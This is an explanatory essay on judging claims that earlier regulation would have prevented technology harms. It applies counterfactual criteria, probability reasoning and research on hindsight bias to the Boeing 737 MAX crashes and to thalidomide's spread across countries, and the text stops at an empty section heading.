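# How to judge claims that earlier intervention would have prevented a technology harm

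## What a claim of missed prevention says

A prevention claim is a claim that a specific earlier action would have prevented or reduced a harm caused by a technology. The action might be a law that a legislature rejected or a recall that a manufacturer delayed. Lawyers use such claims to assign blame, and campaigners use them to argue for rules on newer technologies. Each claim rests on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can observe what did not happen, so historians and political scientists have developed rules for judging counterfactuals, and psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome shifts people's judgment.

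For much of the twentieth century, refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and exhaust fumes spread the lead. The claim that millions of children would have escaped lead poisoning if governments had acted sooner leaves most of the details open, including which governments it refers to. "Acted" could mean a ban, a limit on lead per litre or a warning at the pump, and "sooner" could mean before the first sale or fifty years into the trade. The claim also doesn't specify how many of the poisonings the action would have prevented, or by what date.

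The political scientist Jack Levy puts clarity first among his criteria for counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). His example is the claim that the First World War would not have happened had the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand survived in 1914. It matters whether the assassin never fired, missed altogether, or missed the archduke and killed his wife, because Austria-Hungary would have responded differently to each. It also matters whether "no war" means no war that summer or none for several years. But each added detail makes that exact imagined past less likely, so Levy recommends a moderate degree of precision. For leaded petrol, "a national ban on sale in 1925 would have at least halved children's exposure by 1970" is about right, because it is specific enough to be wrong but does not describe what would have happened in every year in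 between.

### The four links

For a prevention claim to hold, an authority must adopt the action, the people it binds must obey it, the action must block the cause of the harm, and nothing equally harmful may replace what the action removed, a failure called substitution. Multiplying rough probabilities for each condition gives a rough probability that all four hold. The example below uses invented numbers for a rule that a legislature might have passed.

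| Link | Question | Probability, given the links above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Would the legislature have passed the rule? | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Compliance | Would firms have obeyed it? | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Effect | Would it have blocked the cause of the harm? | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| No substitution | Would the harm have stayed away, with no equally harmful replacement? | 0.9 | 0.25 |

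The rule would probably not have prevented the harm, even though every entry looks favourable or at worst even. Four links with a probability of 0.9 each would still give only a 0.66 chance of prevention. Levy points out that the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, and concludes that detailed predictions at the end of long causal chains are usually unlikely to be right.

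The third column carries the condition "given the links above", and people who skip it get the wrong answer. In symbols, with A for adoption, C for compliance, E for effect and N for no substitution:

P(prevented) = P(A) × P(C given A) × P(E given A and C) × P(N given A, C and E)

Suppose the rule's sponsors drafted a strict version that would have blocked the harm with probability 0.9. Legislatures bargain, however, and in four out of five of the imagined pasts in which some version passes, it is a weaker one that would have blocked the harm with probability 0.65. The effect link should then be 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.7. A campaigner who uses 0.9 instead raises the product from 0.25 to 0.32 by combining the chance that any version passes with the effect of the strict version.

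The estimate also depends heavily on where the speaker starts. "Had the rule been in force" assumes the rule was adopted, which sets the first link to 1 and brings the product to about 0.50. "Had Congress listened to the scientists" doesn't assume adoption. Two people who start from these different assumptions can disagree about whether a rule would have prevented a harm, even though both may have calculated correctly.

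The product is the chance that the whole chain holds, but even then the intervention may avert only part of the harm. If it would have averted half, the expected share of harm averted in the worked example is about an eighth. Multiplying along a single chain can also understate the chance of prevention, because it leaves out other routes to the same result. Suppose the bill fails, but there is one chance in five that the debate frightens manufacturers into fixing the product anyway. That adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, and raises the total chance of prevention to 0.35. Multiplying many doubtful steps without looking for other routes can make almost any harm seem unpreventable. Levy asks analysts to identify such alternative paths where they exist.

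### Worked, foreseeable, worthwhile

Whether an action would have worked is a separate question from whether people at the time had grounds to expect the harm (foreseeability) and from whether the action's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks. A medical case from a psychology experiment illustrates the difference. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead, and in one version of the story the patient dies.

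Declining to operate would certainly have prevented that death. The death was foreseeable as an 8% risk, but no one could have foreseen that this particular man would die. The operation was still a sensible choice. Suppose a hundred such patients have surgery, and the longer life expectancy applies to those who survive it. Eight lose about ten years each, or 80 years in all, and 92 gain five years each, or 460 in all. The operation therefore adds far more years of life than it takes away, even before counting the relief from pain.

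When people claim that a technology harm could have been prevented, they can make the same jump from "it would have worked" to "they should have done it". The downsides of intervening are easy to overlook because many of them fall outside the case under discussion. If regulators had restricted one product because of two worrying reports, then by the same standard they would have restricted every other product with two worrying reports, including those that turned out to be harmless. A fair assessment includes the downsides of all those restrictions.

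The questions overlap in one respect. An authority that had no grounds to expect a harm had little reason to act, so poor foreseeability makes it less likely that the intervention would have been adopted. It doesn't rule adoption out, because governments sometimes do the useful thing for an unrelated reason. Conversely, a harm may have been obvious to specialists for years while a ban still had no chance of passing.

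### Tests for a sound counterfactual

Some historians think counterfactuals are worthless. E. H. Carr called them parlour games, and critics who share his view object that whoever tells the story picks the turning point, invents what follows and reaches the conclusion they started with. Levy takes this danger seriously and writes of "counterfactuals of convenience", but he argues that nobody can explain events without them, because calling one thing a cause of another nearly always implies that changing the first would probably have changed the second. Tetlock and Belkin (2020, first published in 1996) proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones, and Levy revised and extended their list.

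Besides being clear, a claim should rewrite as little history as possible. A failed assassination is a small change. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a huge one, because whatever produced it would have altered so much else that nobody could trace the results. Levy judges changes to decisions by how close the people concerned came to choosing otherwise, and why they did not. If they missed an option through some accident in the flow of information, it is fair to imagine them taking it. If they rejected it because they expected its disadvantages to outweigh its benefits, or feared a political backlash, the change is not small. Prevention claims often run into this problem. When someone says an agency should have banned a technology, the agency has often considered a ban and rejected it under pressure from industry, and the analyst then has to say what would have removed the pressure.

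Levy reports the historian Paul Schroeder's complaint that small changes alter too little to explain anything and large ones alter too much. Levy replies that small events sometimes have very large effects, citing the disputed Florida ballots that settled the American presidential election of 2000.

The imagined past also has to be consistent with itself and with what is known. Levy cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways and supposed that other technologies, including the motor car, would have filled the gap. Jon Elster pointed out that a society with the technology for cars would also have had the technology for railways. An argument about a banned product can fail in the same way if it removes the product but keeps a later invention that depended on it. Checking consistency with known facts takes detailed work.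 Frank Harvey examined whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq had he won in 2000. He went through Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore probably would have.

A claim of missed prevention must also rest on a general rule that can be checked in real cases, because nobody can observe what would have happened. If a limit on lead in petrol would have lowered the amount of lead in children's blood in one country, then blood lead should have fallen in places that did impose a limit. A rule made up for one case, with no application elsewhere, does not support the claim.

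Levy's additions matter a good deal for technology. He prefers short spans of time, because every extra year gives unrelated events a chance to affect the outcome. He also asks whether history might have returned to its old course. An attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often named as a cause of escalation in Vietnam, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that Pleikus were like streetcars, because if you miss one, another soon comes. Substitution can have the same effect in technology, since a company that loses one additive has every reason to look for another.

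Last, the analyst should compare the favoured counterfactual with its best rival and judge both by the same criteria. People do not do this naturally, and expertise helps little. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) reported that professional observers of world politics rejected the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it undermined their preferred account of the past. Experts who strongly preferred simple, settled answers were especially prone to this. Committed supporters and opponents of regulation would probably treat near misses in their own field much the same way.

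### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical-safety journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel descriptions, about 150 words long, of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group was not told what had happened. Four other groups were each told that a different one of the outcomes was true, so most of them were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the description.

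In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people who had been told of an outcome rated it more likely than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Among English-speaking students, those told no outcome gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 if they believed the British had won and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Warning signs in an accident file likewise seem more important once the reader knows about the accident.

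A second experiment asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points. A third asked 94 students to guess what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and the gap was 8.7. Neither trying to ignore the outcome nor trying to take the view of people who didn't know it reduced the gap much, and a judge of foreseeability has to take that view. Fischhoff allowed that some of the shift might be reasonable, since people can learn something about a situation from its outcome, but he doubted that such learning explained the shift.

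*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; their pooled estimate was 0.12. The bias probably exists, but its size varies a great deal with the task, and a claimant's knowledge of the outcome is not enough reason to dismiss a prevention claim. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect,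 but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. Memos, test results and minutes written before the harm are well suited to that.

Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey's bypass case was one of fifteen they gave to 20 students, who rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Because the students saw the 8% figure both times, a revised view of the odds should not explain the difference. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded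 and 0.68 when it failed. Even the 44 participants who had said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to prevention claims, because participants learned how the rejected option would have turned out. A man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. A regulator who declined to act is in the same position, and people rate her decision lower when they learn that the rejected rule would have worked.

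*Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, describes the two biases as independent effects, so correcting for one leaves the other in place. Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders cannot see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a fair first reason to suspect a bad decision, and more so if the decision-maker has a motive to hide things. Manufacturers often fit that description. Baron and Hershey also note that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that went well. Anyone who learns about early warnings only from such commissions is selecting on the outcome, which means drawing lessons only from cases chosen because the harm occurred.

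### Collingridge's dilemma

Even an analyst who avoids all these errors will find it difficult to say when the missed action should have come. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody can yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

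Of the four links, an early date makes compliance easier but adoption harder, because the legislature has little reason to act. By a later date the legislature has a reason, but the industry has the money to resist. Many prevention claims combine, without acknowledging it, the knowledge of the later period with the freedom to act of the earlier one. A careful claimant has to name a moment when enough people knew enough and the technology was still easy enough to change, and such a moment may never have existed.

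Collingridge advised governments to keep decisions reversible rather than forbid whatever they cannot yet assess. He recommended introducing technologies in small steps, building them and their infrastructure so that people can alter them later, and setting things up so that mistakes come to light quickly and do little damage. A prevention claim can therefore name measures short of a ban, such as a trial period or a duty to collect data. A legislature is more likely to adopt these, so the claim's adoption link is stronger. Its effect link is usually weaker, because data prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. Reversible measures also do less damage when the alarm is false, which improves the claim's answer to the question of cost.

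### Three methods

Levy thinks counterfactual reasoning should be combined with other kinds of evidence rather than used alone. Process tracing tests a causal explanation of one case against detailed evidence about each step between cause and outcome. It suits disputes such as whether regulators could have prevented the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. A comparative case study infers an effect by comparing similar places or periods that differ in the action being studied, such as a country that licensed a drug and one that held it back. When neither documents nor a comparison can settle a question about a causal link, researchers can use structured expert judgment, which collects numerical estimates from experts through a fixed procedure that tests or corrects their judgment.

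## Boeing 737 MAX: would grounding after the first crash have prevented the second?

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a new version of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had certified the design, let the MAX keep flying between the two crashes. The prevention claim is that the 157 people on flight 302 would have lived if the FAA had grounded the MAX after the first crash.

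Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. This software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply against the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Much of the evidence about the months between the crashes comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgments are harsh, but it quotes internal emails, letters and interviews at length, so readers can often separate the evidence from the staff's conclusions.

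### Four tests for a piece of evidence

The political scientist Andrew Bennett describes process tracing in a chapter of Damonte and Negri (2023), *Causality in Policy Studies*. An investigator lists the rival explanations of an event, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more probable under that explanation than under its rivals. Bennett uses Stephen Van Evera's names for four kinds of evidence. In the three days after the second crash, the FAA had to decide whether MCAS had brought down the Ethiopian aircraft too, and that problem illustrates all four.

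A *straw in the wind* is evidence that shifts the odds slightly, whichever way it turns out. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, as the Lion Air one had. A shared fault would make that somewhat more likely, but many other faults also show up early in a flight.

A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, though passing proves little. A murder suspect must have been in the same city as the victim, but so were many other people. MCAS worked only when the wing flaps were retracted. At the crash site, investigators found that the device that moves the flaps was in the retracted position. If it had been extended, that would have almost ruled out MCAS. But pilots normally retract the flaps soon after take-off, so the finding was not strong evidence for MCAS.

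*Smoking-gun* evidence strongly supports an explanation if found, but its absence weakens the explanation only slightly. On 13 March Boeing showed FAA officials overlaid traces of the two flights, and the manoeuvres matched. The match was strong evidence of a shared fault, because two unrelated faults would rarely produce the same manoeuvres. A mismatch would have been weaker evidence against a shared fault, because two crews responding to the same fault may fly differently.

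A *doubly decisive* test supports one explanation and eliminates the others. Bennett's example is a bank camera that records a robber's face. The equivalent here was the Ethiopian aircraft's flight data recorder, which would show whether a false sensor reading had led to automatic nose-down commands. The FAA did not yet have the recorder's data when it grounded the fleet that afternoon.

### From tests to odds

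Bayes' theorem puts numbers on these tests. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. The theorem then says:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose an official puts the odds that MCAS caused the Ethiopian crash at 1 to 1. She judges that matching flight traces would turn up with probability 0.45 if MCAS was the cause and 0.05 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.05 = 9, so her odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. A colleague who started at odds of 1 to 9 would reach only 1 to 1, or 0.5, from the same evidence.

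The table applies the same calculation to each test, starting from even odds each time. The probabilities of finding the evidence are invented.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if MCAS was the cause | Chance if it was not | Probability of MCAS if found | Probability of MCAS if the opposite is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Crash within minutes of take-off | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
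| Hoop | Flaps retracted | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | Flight traces match | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Doubly decisive | Recorder shows automatic nose-down commands after a false reading | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An investigator can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence if each is independent of the others once the cause is known. The flaps and the matching traces together give odds of about 11 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. The four names mark points on a continuous scale, and real evidence usually falls between them.

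Bennett warns that researchers who use process tracing can never be fully certain, because the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of. He advises them to look as hard for evidence of rival explanations as for evidence of their favourite, and to give less weight to sources with an interest in the answer. Boeing, the FAA and the committee's staff all had such an interest.

### The months between the crashes

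On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both told pilots facing unwanted nose-down movement to follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that helps set the aircraft's pitch. Neither mentioned MCAS, because the FAA had removed a reference to it from an early draft of the directive. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the agency, said the name might have confused crews in an emergency because it was not in their manuals.

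Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people work with machines, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It listed many possible symptoms but did not help pilots tell an MCAS failure from other faults, and it did not require any training. The cues of an MCAS failure also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

The deleted reference to MCAS is useful evidence of what the FAA knew. Dickson told a hearing in December 2019 that after the first crash "we really didn't know what the root cause" was. But officials would hardly have drafted a warning about MCAS within nine days of the crash unless they already suspected it, so the draft is close to conclusive evidence that they did. Dickson later confirmed in written answers that, by the time the FAA issued the directive, it had decided that the permanent remedy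 was to redesign MCAS. The draft was also written before the second crash, so hindsight cannot have influenced it.

At a meeting on 27 November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software change would take "maybe six weeks-ish", which would have meant early January. The FAA expected the change by July 2019. On 1 March the agency agreed that simulator tests of Boeing's proposed training for the new software would begin on 13 March. The fleet was still grounded when the committee published its report in September 2020.

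FAA staff completed a risk analysis on 3 December and presented it to an internal review board eight days later. They forecast more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The House Transportation Committee gives the fleet as 4,800 aircraft and its life as 30 years. The American television programme Good Morning America gave the period as about 45 years and reported that the FAA meant the analysis to set a timetable for the fix. The forecast took account of the emergency directive already in force and assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond properly to an MCAS malfunction.

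The FAA became no more inclined to act over the winter. In February 2019 its office for overseeing Boeing drafted a review that found no breach of regulations in how Boeing had developed MCAS. On 14 February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

After the second crash, other regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. By 12 March, those in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had done so, and airlines in several more countries had stopped flying it. That evening the FAA announced that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX at three o'clock the next afternoon, after seeing the matching traces and the evidence about the flaps.

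The FAA's three-day delay is evidence about whether it came close to grounding the MAX in December. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that it did. An agency that had come close would probably have acted quickly after a second, similar crash, so suppose they also give the delay a probability of 0.1 if the FAA had come close and 0.6 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then one sixth, and the probability that the FAA had come close drops from 0.5 to about 0.14.

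### Three ways to have prevented it

The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, required fuller disclosure and training, or certified the design more strictly in the first place. The probabilities below are rough judgments based on the evidence discussed after the table. The table leaves out the substitution link because it hardly matters here: airlines would mostly have flown older 737s, which did not have MCAS.

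| Intervention | Adopted | Obeyed | Blocks the cause | All three | If adopted and obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA grounds the MAX in December 2018 and other regulators follow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| FAA names MCAS and requires simulator training before March 2019 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Before certification in 2017, FAA requires MCAS to compare two sensors | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.9 |

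A grounding that applied in Ethiopia would almost certainly have prevented the second crash. It could have failed only if the FAA had lifted it too early, and the new software was not ready by March. The FAA's eventual order covered American airlines and American territory, and only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft then in service belonged to American carriers, so Ethiopia's regulator would have had to follow. It probably would have, given how readily other regulators acted in March without the FAA. The least certain step is whether the FAA would have ordered a grounding at all. Bahrami told the committee's staff that what the FAA learned after the Lion Air crash had raised no serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to step in.

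Naming MCAS in the directive would have been a small change, since the FAA had already drafted the words. But most of the information came out anyway. On 10 November Boeing sent all operators a description of MCAS, and within two days newspapers were reporting that pilots had not known about it. The second crash came four months later. That crash would have been unlikely if knowing about MCAS were enough to save an aircraft, so the claim has to rest on training.

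Boeing resisted training. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots only read written material, and it maintained that MCAS did not affect flight safety. Simulators were also scarce. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 had written that some customers could not cope with a simulator requirement. The table therefore gives only an even chance that the Ethiopian crew would have had the training in time.

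Training would not have guaranteed a recovery either. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee also cites a 2016 dissertation's conclusion that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock. Practice would have made the failure less surprising, but a crew would still have had to identify it close to the ground, among several simultaneous warnings.

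Stricter certification could have prevented both crashes and saved 346 people, while the other two measures could have saved only the 157 on the second flight. The MAX had two of the relevant sensors, and on the Lion Air aircraft they disagreed because a repair firm had miscalibrated one by 21 degrees. Software that required both sensors to agree would not have acted on the bad reading.

The FAA might have required this if it had understood the risk. In June 2016 a Boeing employee who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues what would happen if the sensor was faulty. An engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. This looks like the kind of accidental gap in information that, by Levy's criteria, makes it fair to imagine a different decision.

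Boeing had a financial reason to avoid changes that might require more pilot training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the old 737 and the MAX. The FAA's draft review concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations, so enforcing them more firmly might not have been enough. The agency would have needed stricter rules or better information from Boeing.

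### What the forecast implied for five months

The FAA's forecast of 15 crashes described what would happen over decades if nobody fixed MCAS, though people often quote it as if the FAA had expected another crash soon. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years come to one crash for every 9,600 years of aircraft service. The fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 between the two crashes, so an average of about 313 aircraft flew for 132 days, or 0.36 of a year. That is 113 years of service, and 113 / 9,600 is about 0.012, so the forecast implied a chance of roughly 1 in 85 of a second crash in that period. With a fleet life of 45 years instead of 30, the chance is about 0.8%.

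A worldwide grounding would almost certainly have prevented the second crash, but that doesn't settle whether the FAA was to blame. The forecast put the chance of that crash at about 1%. If the forecast was reasonable, the agency took a small risk that went badly, and judging it by the result would be outcome bias. Waiting until July 2019, with deliveries continuing at the same pace, would have meant a risk of just over 2%. At about 193 deaths per crash, that is between four and five expected deaths, to weigh against the disruption of grounding several hundred aircraft. Regulators would differ on whether those figures justify grounding a fleet.

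But the forecast assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope with the fault. If one crew in ten failed instead, the chance of a crash in those months rises to about 11%, and if one in two failed, to about 45%. Two crews had already met the fault, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. The first landed safely, and the second crashed the next day. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and the FAA was studying the question only because a crew had failed. Still, if 99 crews in 100 could cope, there was only about a 2% chance that either of the two would crash.

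The second crash was itself evidence about the assumed rate of crew failure. It was about 38 times as probable if half of crews fail (0.45) as if one in a hundred do (0.012). That evidence helps to judge whether the forecast was right, but not whether the FAA was careless in December 2018, which depends on what the agency knew or could easily have found out at the time.

The evidence here weighs more heavily against Boeing. The company recorded the test pilot's ten-second response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and it could find no record of having told the FAA. That result would have given the FAA a strong reason to doubt its one-in-a-hundred figure. The FAA's share of the blame is harder to measure because it refused to give the committee its internal messages about the forecast or to say who had seen it, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details.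 If senior FAA officials never saw the forecast, the agency's failure was mainly one of communication, but if they did, they knowingly accepted the risk.

### Can one case show what would have happened otherwise?

In 2015 the philosopher Rosa Runhardt raised an objection to process tracing in general, which Wang (2026) describes and replies to in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*. Runhardt argued that a causal claim implies a counterfactual, but the record of a case describes only what happened. Her example is a study of the Second Chechen War, which traced a path from the arrival of foreign fighters, through the training camps they set up, to the use of suicide bombing. The study showed that each step occurred, but not that there would have been fewer bombings without the camps.

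Runhardt's remedy was to find similar cases without the supposed cause, such as comparable wars without foreign fighters. Wang replies that complex events rarely have close enough matches, and that evidence from within a case still has value without them. Runhardt accepted in 2021 that tracing evidence within a case could be reliable in some circumstances.

Wang answers that different causes leave different marks on the outcome. One of his examples is Vesla Weaver's study of harsh American crime laws in the late 1960s. Weaver argued that conservative politicians, after losing the fight over civil rights, used crime to regain control over racial policy. Another explanation is that they were responding to public anger. One of the laws moved federal police grants from cities, whose governments often included liberal and Black officials, to state governors. Voters had no reason to know or care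 about this technical change, so it fits Weaver's explanation better.

MCAS left a mark of this kind. Boeing's bulletin of 6 November explained that the system could push the nose down for up to ten seconds, and start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches that countered it. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times. A pilot's mistake, bad weather or a broken part would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Investigators could therefore connect the software to the dive without an identical flight that lacked MCAS, provided they knew how engineers had programmed it. Wang accepts that his tests depend on such background knowledge and calls his answer a partial solution.

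Background knowledge is nearly enough to judge the effect of a grounding, because we know without a comparison that a parked aircraft will not dive into the ground. Wang describes an approach by the philosophers Yafeng Shan and Jon Williamson in which an established mechanism, together with the details of a case, supports a conclusion about what would have happened without the cause.

The objection is stronger against claims about what people would have done. Wang discusses preemption, in which a backup cause would have produced the same result without the actual one. People who are blocked from reaching a goal one way tend to try another. If the December review board had recommended grounding the MAX, senior officials might have overruled it, or Boeing might have persuaded them to accept a warning instead. The FAA's files can show why it kept the fleet flying, but they are poor evidence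 of how it would have responded to different advice. The behaviour of other regulators is better evidence that grounding was a realistic choice. When ten of them acted in March, the FAA said that none had given it data to justify doing the same.

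## Thalidomide and OxyContin: comparing places with and without early controls

Runhardt's remedy for the limits of a single case was to find a similar case without the supposed cause. Drugs suit this approach because companies often launch the same tablet in many countries or states within a few years, under different rules, and doctors record the deaths and injuries that follow.

Wagenaar and Komro (2023), in *Natural Experiments*, describe the perfect comparison as one between the same people in the same place at the same time, with and without a law. Nobody can observe both, so researchers need a substitute for the case they can't observe. If they could choose at random which places got the law, the remaining places would serve well, because on average the two groups would differ only in whether they had the law. Legislatures rarely allow this, so researchers compare places that made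 different choices about the law for their own reasons.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the logic of such comparisons in 1843 as the method of difference. If a harm occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases are alike in every circumstance but one, that circumstance is the cause of the harm or a necessary part of the cause. No two countries are that alike, so political scientists use a looser version, the most-similar design. They pick cases that differ on the factor they want to study but match on anything else that could plausibly affect the outcome.

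### Thalidomide in six countries

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. When women took it early in pregnancy, it could stop the child's limbs and organs from forming properly. The review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* puts the number of children with severe defects at over 10,000 between 1957 and 1962.

| Country | Status of the drug | Withdrawal | Affected children |
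|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | On sale from 1957 | 26 November 1961 | Several thousand births |
| Britain | On sale | 2 December 1961 | More than 400 survivors |
| Canada | On sale from April 1961 | March 1962 | About 100 survivors |
| Japan | On sale, partly without prescription | September 1962 | 309 on the national register |
| East Germany | Never approved | None needed | Very few |
| United States | Never approved, but given out in trials | None needed | Fewer than 20 births |

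Accurate figures are difficult to find, according to the Thalidomide Trust's *About Thalidomide*, and some counts leave out children who died in infancy. Even so, the gap between countries that sold the drug and countries that did not is far too large to be the result of counting errors.

East and West Germany are the obvious pair to compare. They had been one country until 1945 and shared a language and a medical tradition, but the East German authorities never approved thalidomide. East Germany also had a planned economy, with little reason to import a Western sedative and no manufacturer pressing for a quick decision. The comparison is good evidence that keeping the drug off the market prevented birth defects, but weaker evidence that a West German approval committee would have kept it off under pressure from the manufacturer, Grünenthal.

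Researchers can also compare outcomes within one place. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg had the new type of malformation, while other malformations had not become more common. A general change, such as better record-keeping or an infection that damaged unborn children in many ways, would probably have raised the recorded rates of other malformations too.

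### What a month of delay cost

Thalidomide harmed fetuses during a few weeks early in pregnancy, so withdrawing it reduced the number of affected births about eight months later. Each month of delay added roughly as many affected children as were born in a month while sales were steady.

West Germany had about a million births a year. At Hamburg's rate of 0.17%, about 140 affected children would have been born each month, though this figure is too high if women in Hamburg took more of the drug than women elsewhere. A withdrawal one year earlier would then have spared up to 1,700 children. Doctors had described the new malformation in 1960, and the Thalidomide Trust reports that Grünenthal ignored several reports that the drug was harming babies in the womb. But some inherited conditions cause similar defects, which slowed doctors down, and the first public warning about the drug was a 1961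 letter to *The Lancet* from the Australian doctor William McBride. A withdrawal in late 1960 was therefore possible mainly for people who had seen the company's files.

Britain acted six days after West Germany, so comparing the two doesn't show the effect of delay. Japan waited more than nine months. If its 309 registered cases were spread evenly over about four and a half years of sales, there were between five and six a month, and the delay affected about 50 children. But sales grew over the period, so the last months harmed more children than the average month, and the true number could easily be twice that. In Canada, 11 months of sales left about 100 survivors, or nine a month. The Canadian distributor told officials about the birth defects at the start of December 1961, but sales continued until March, so the delay there affected perhaps 27 children.

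These monthly figures range from about six to 140 because far more pregnant women took the drug in some countries than in others. This variation also affects any estimate of the harm the United States avoided. With about 4.3 million births a year, 11 months of American sales would have harmed about 170 children at Japan's average rate, 900 at Canada's and 6,700 at Hamburg's. Canada is the best guide of the three, since the same company was launching the drug on the same continent in the same year.

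### The rule and the reviewer

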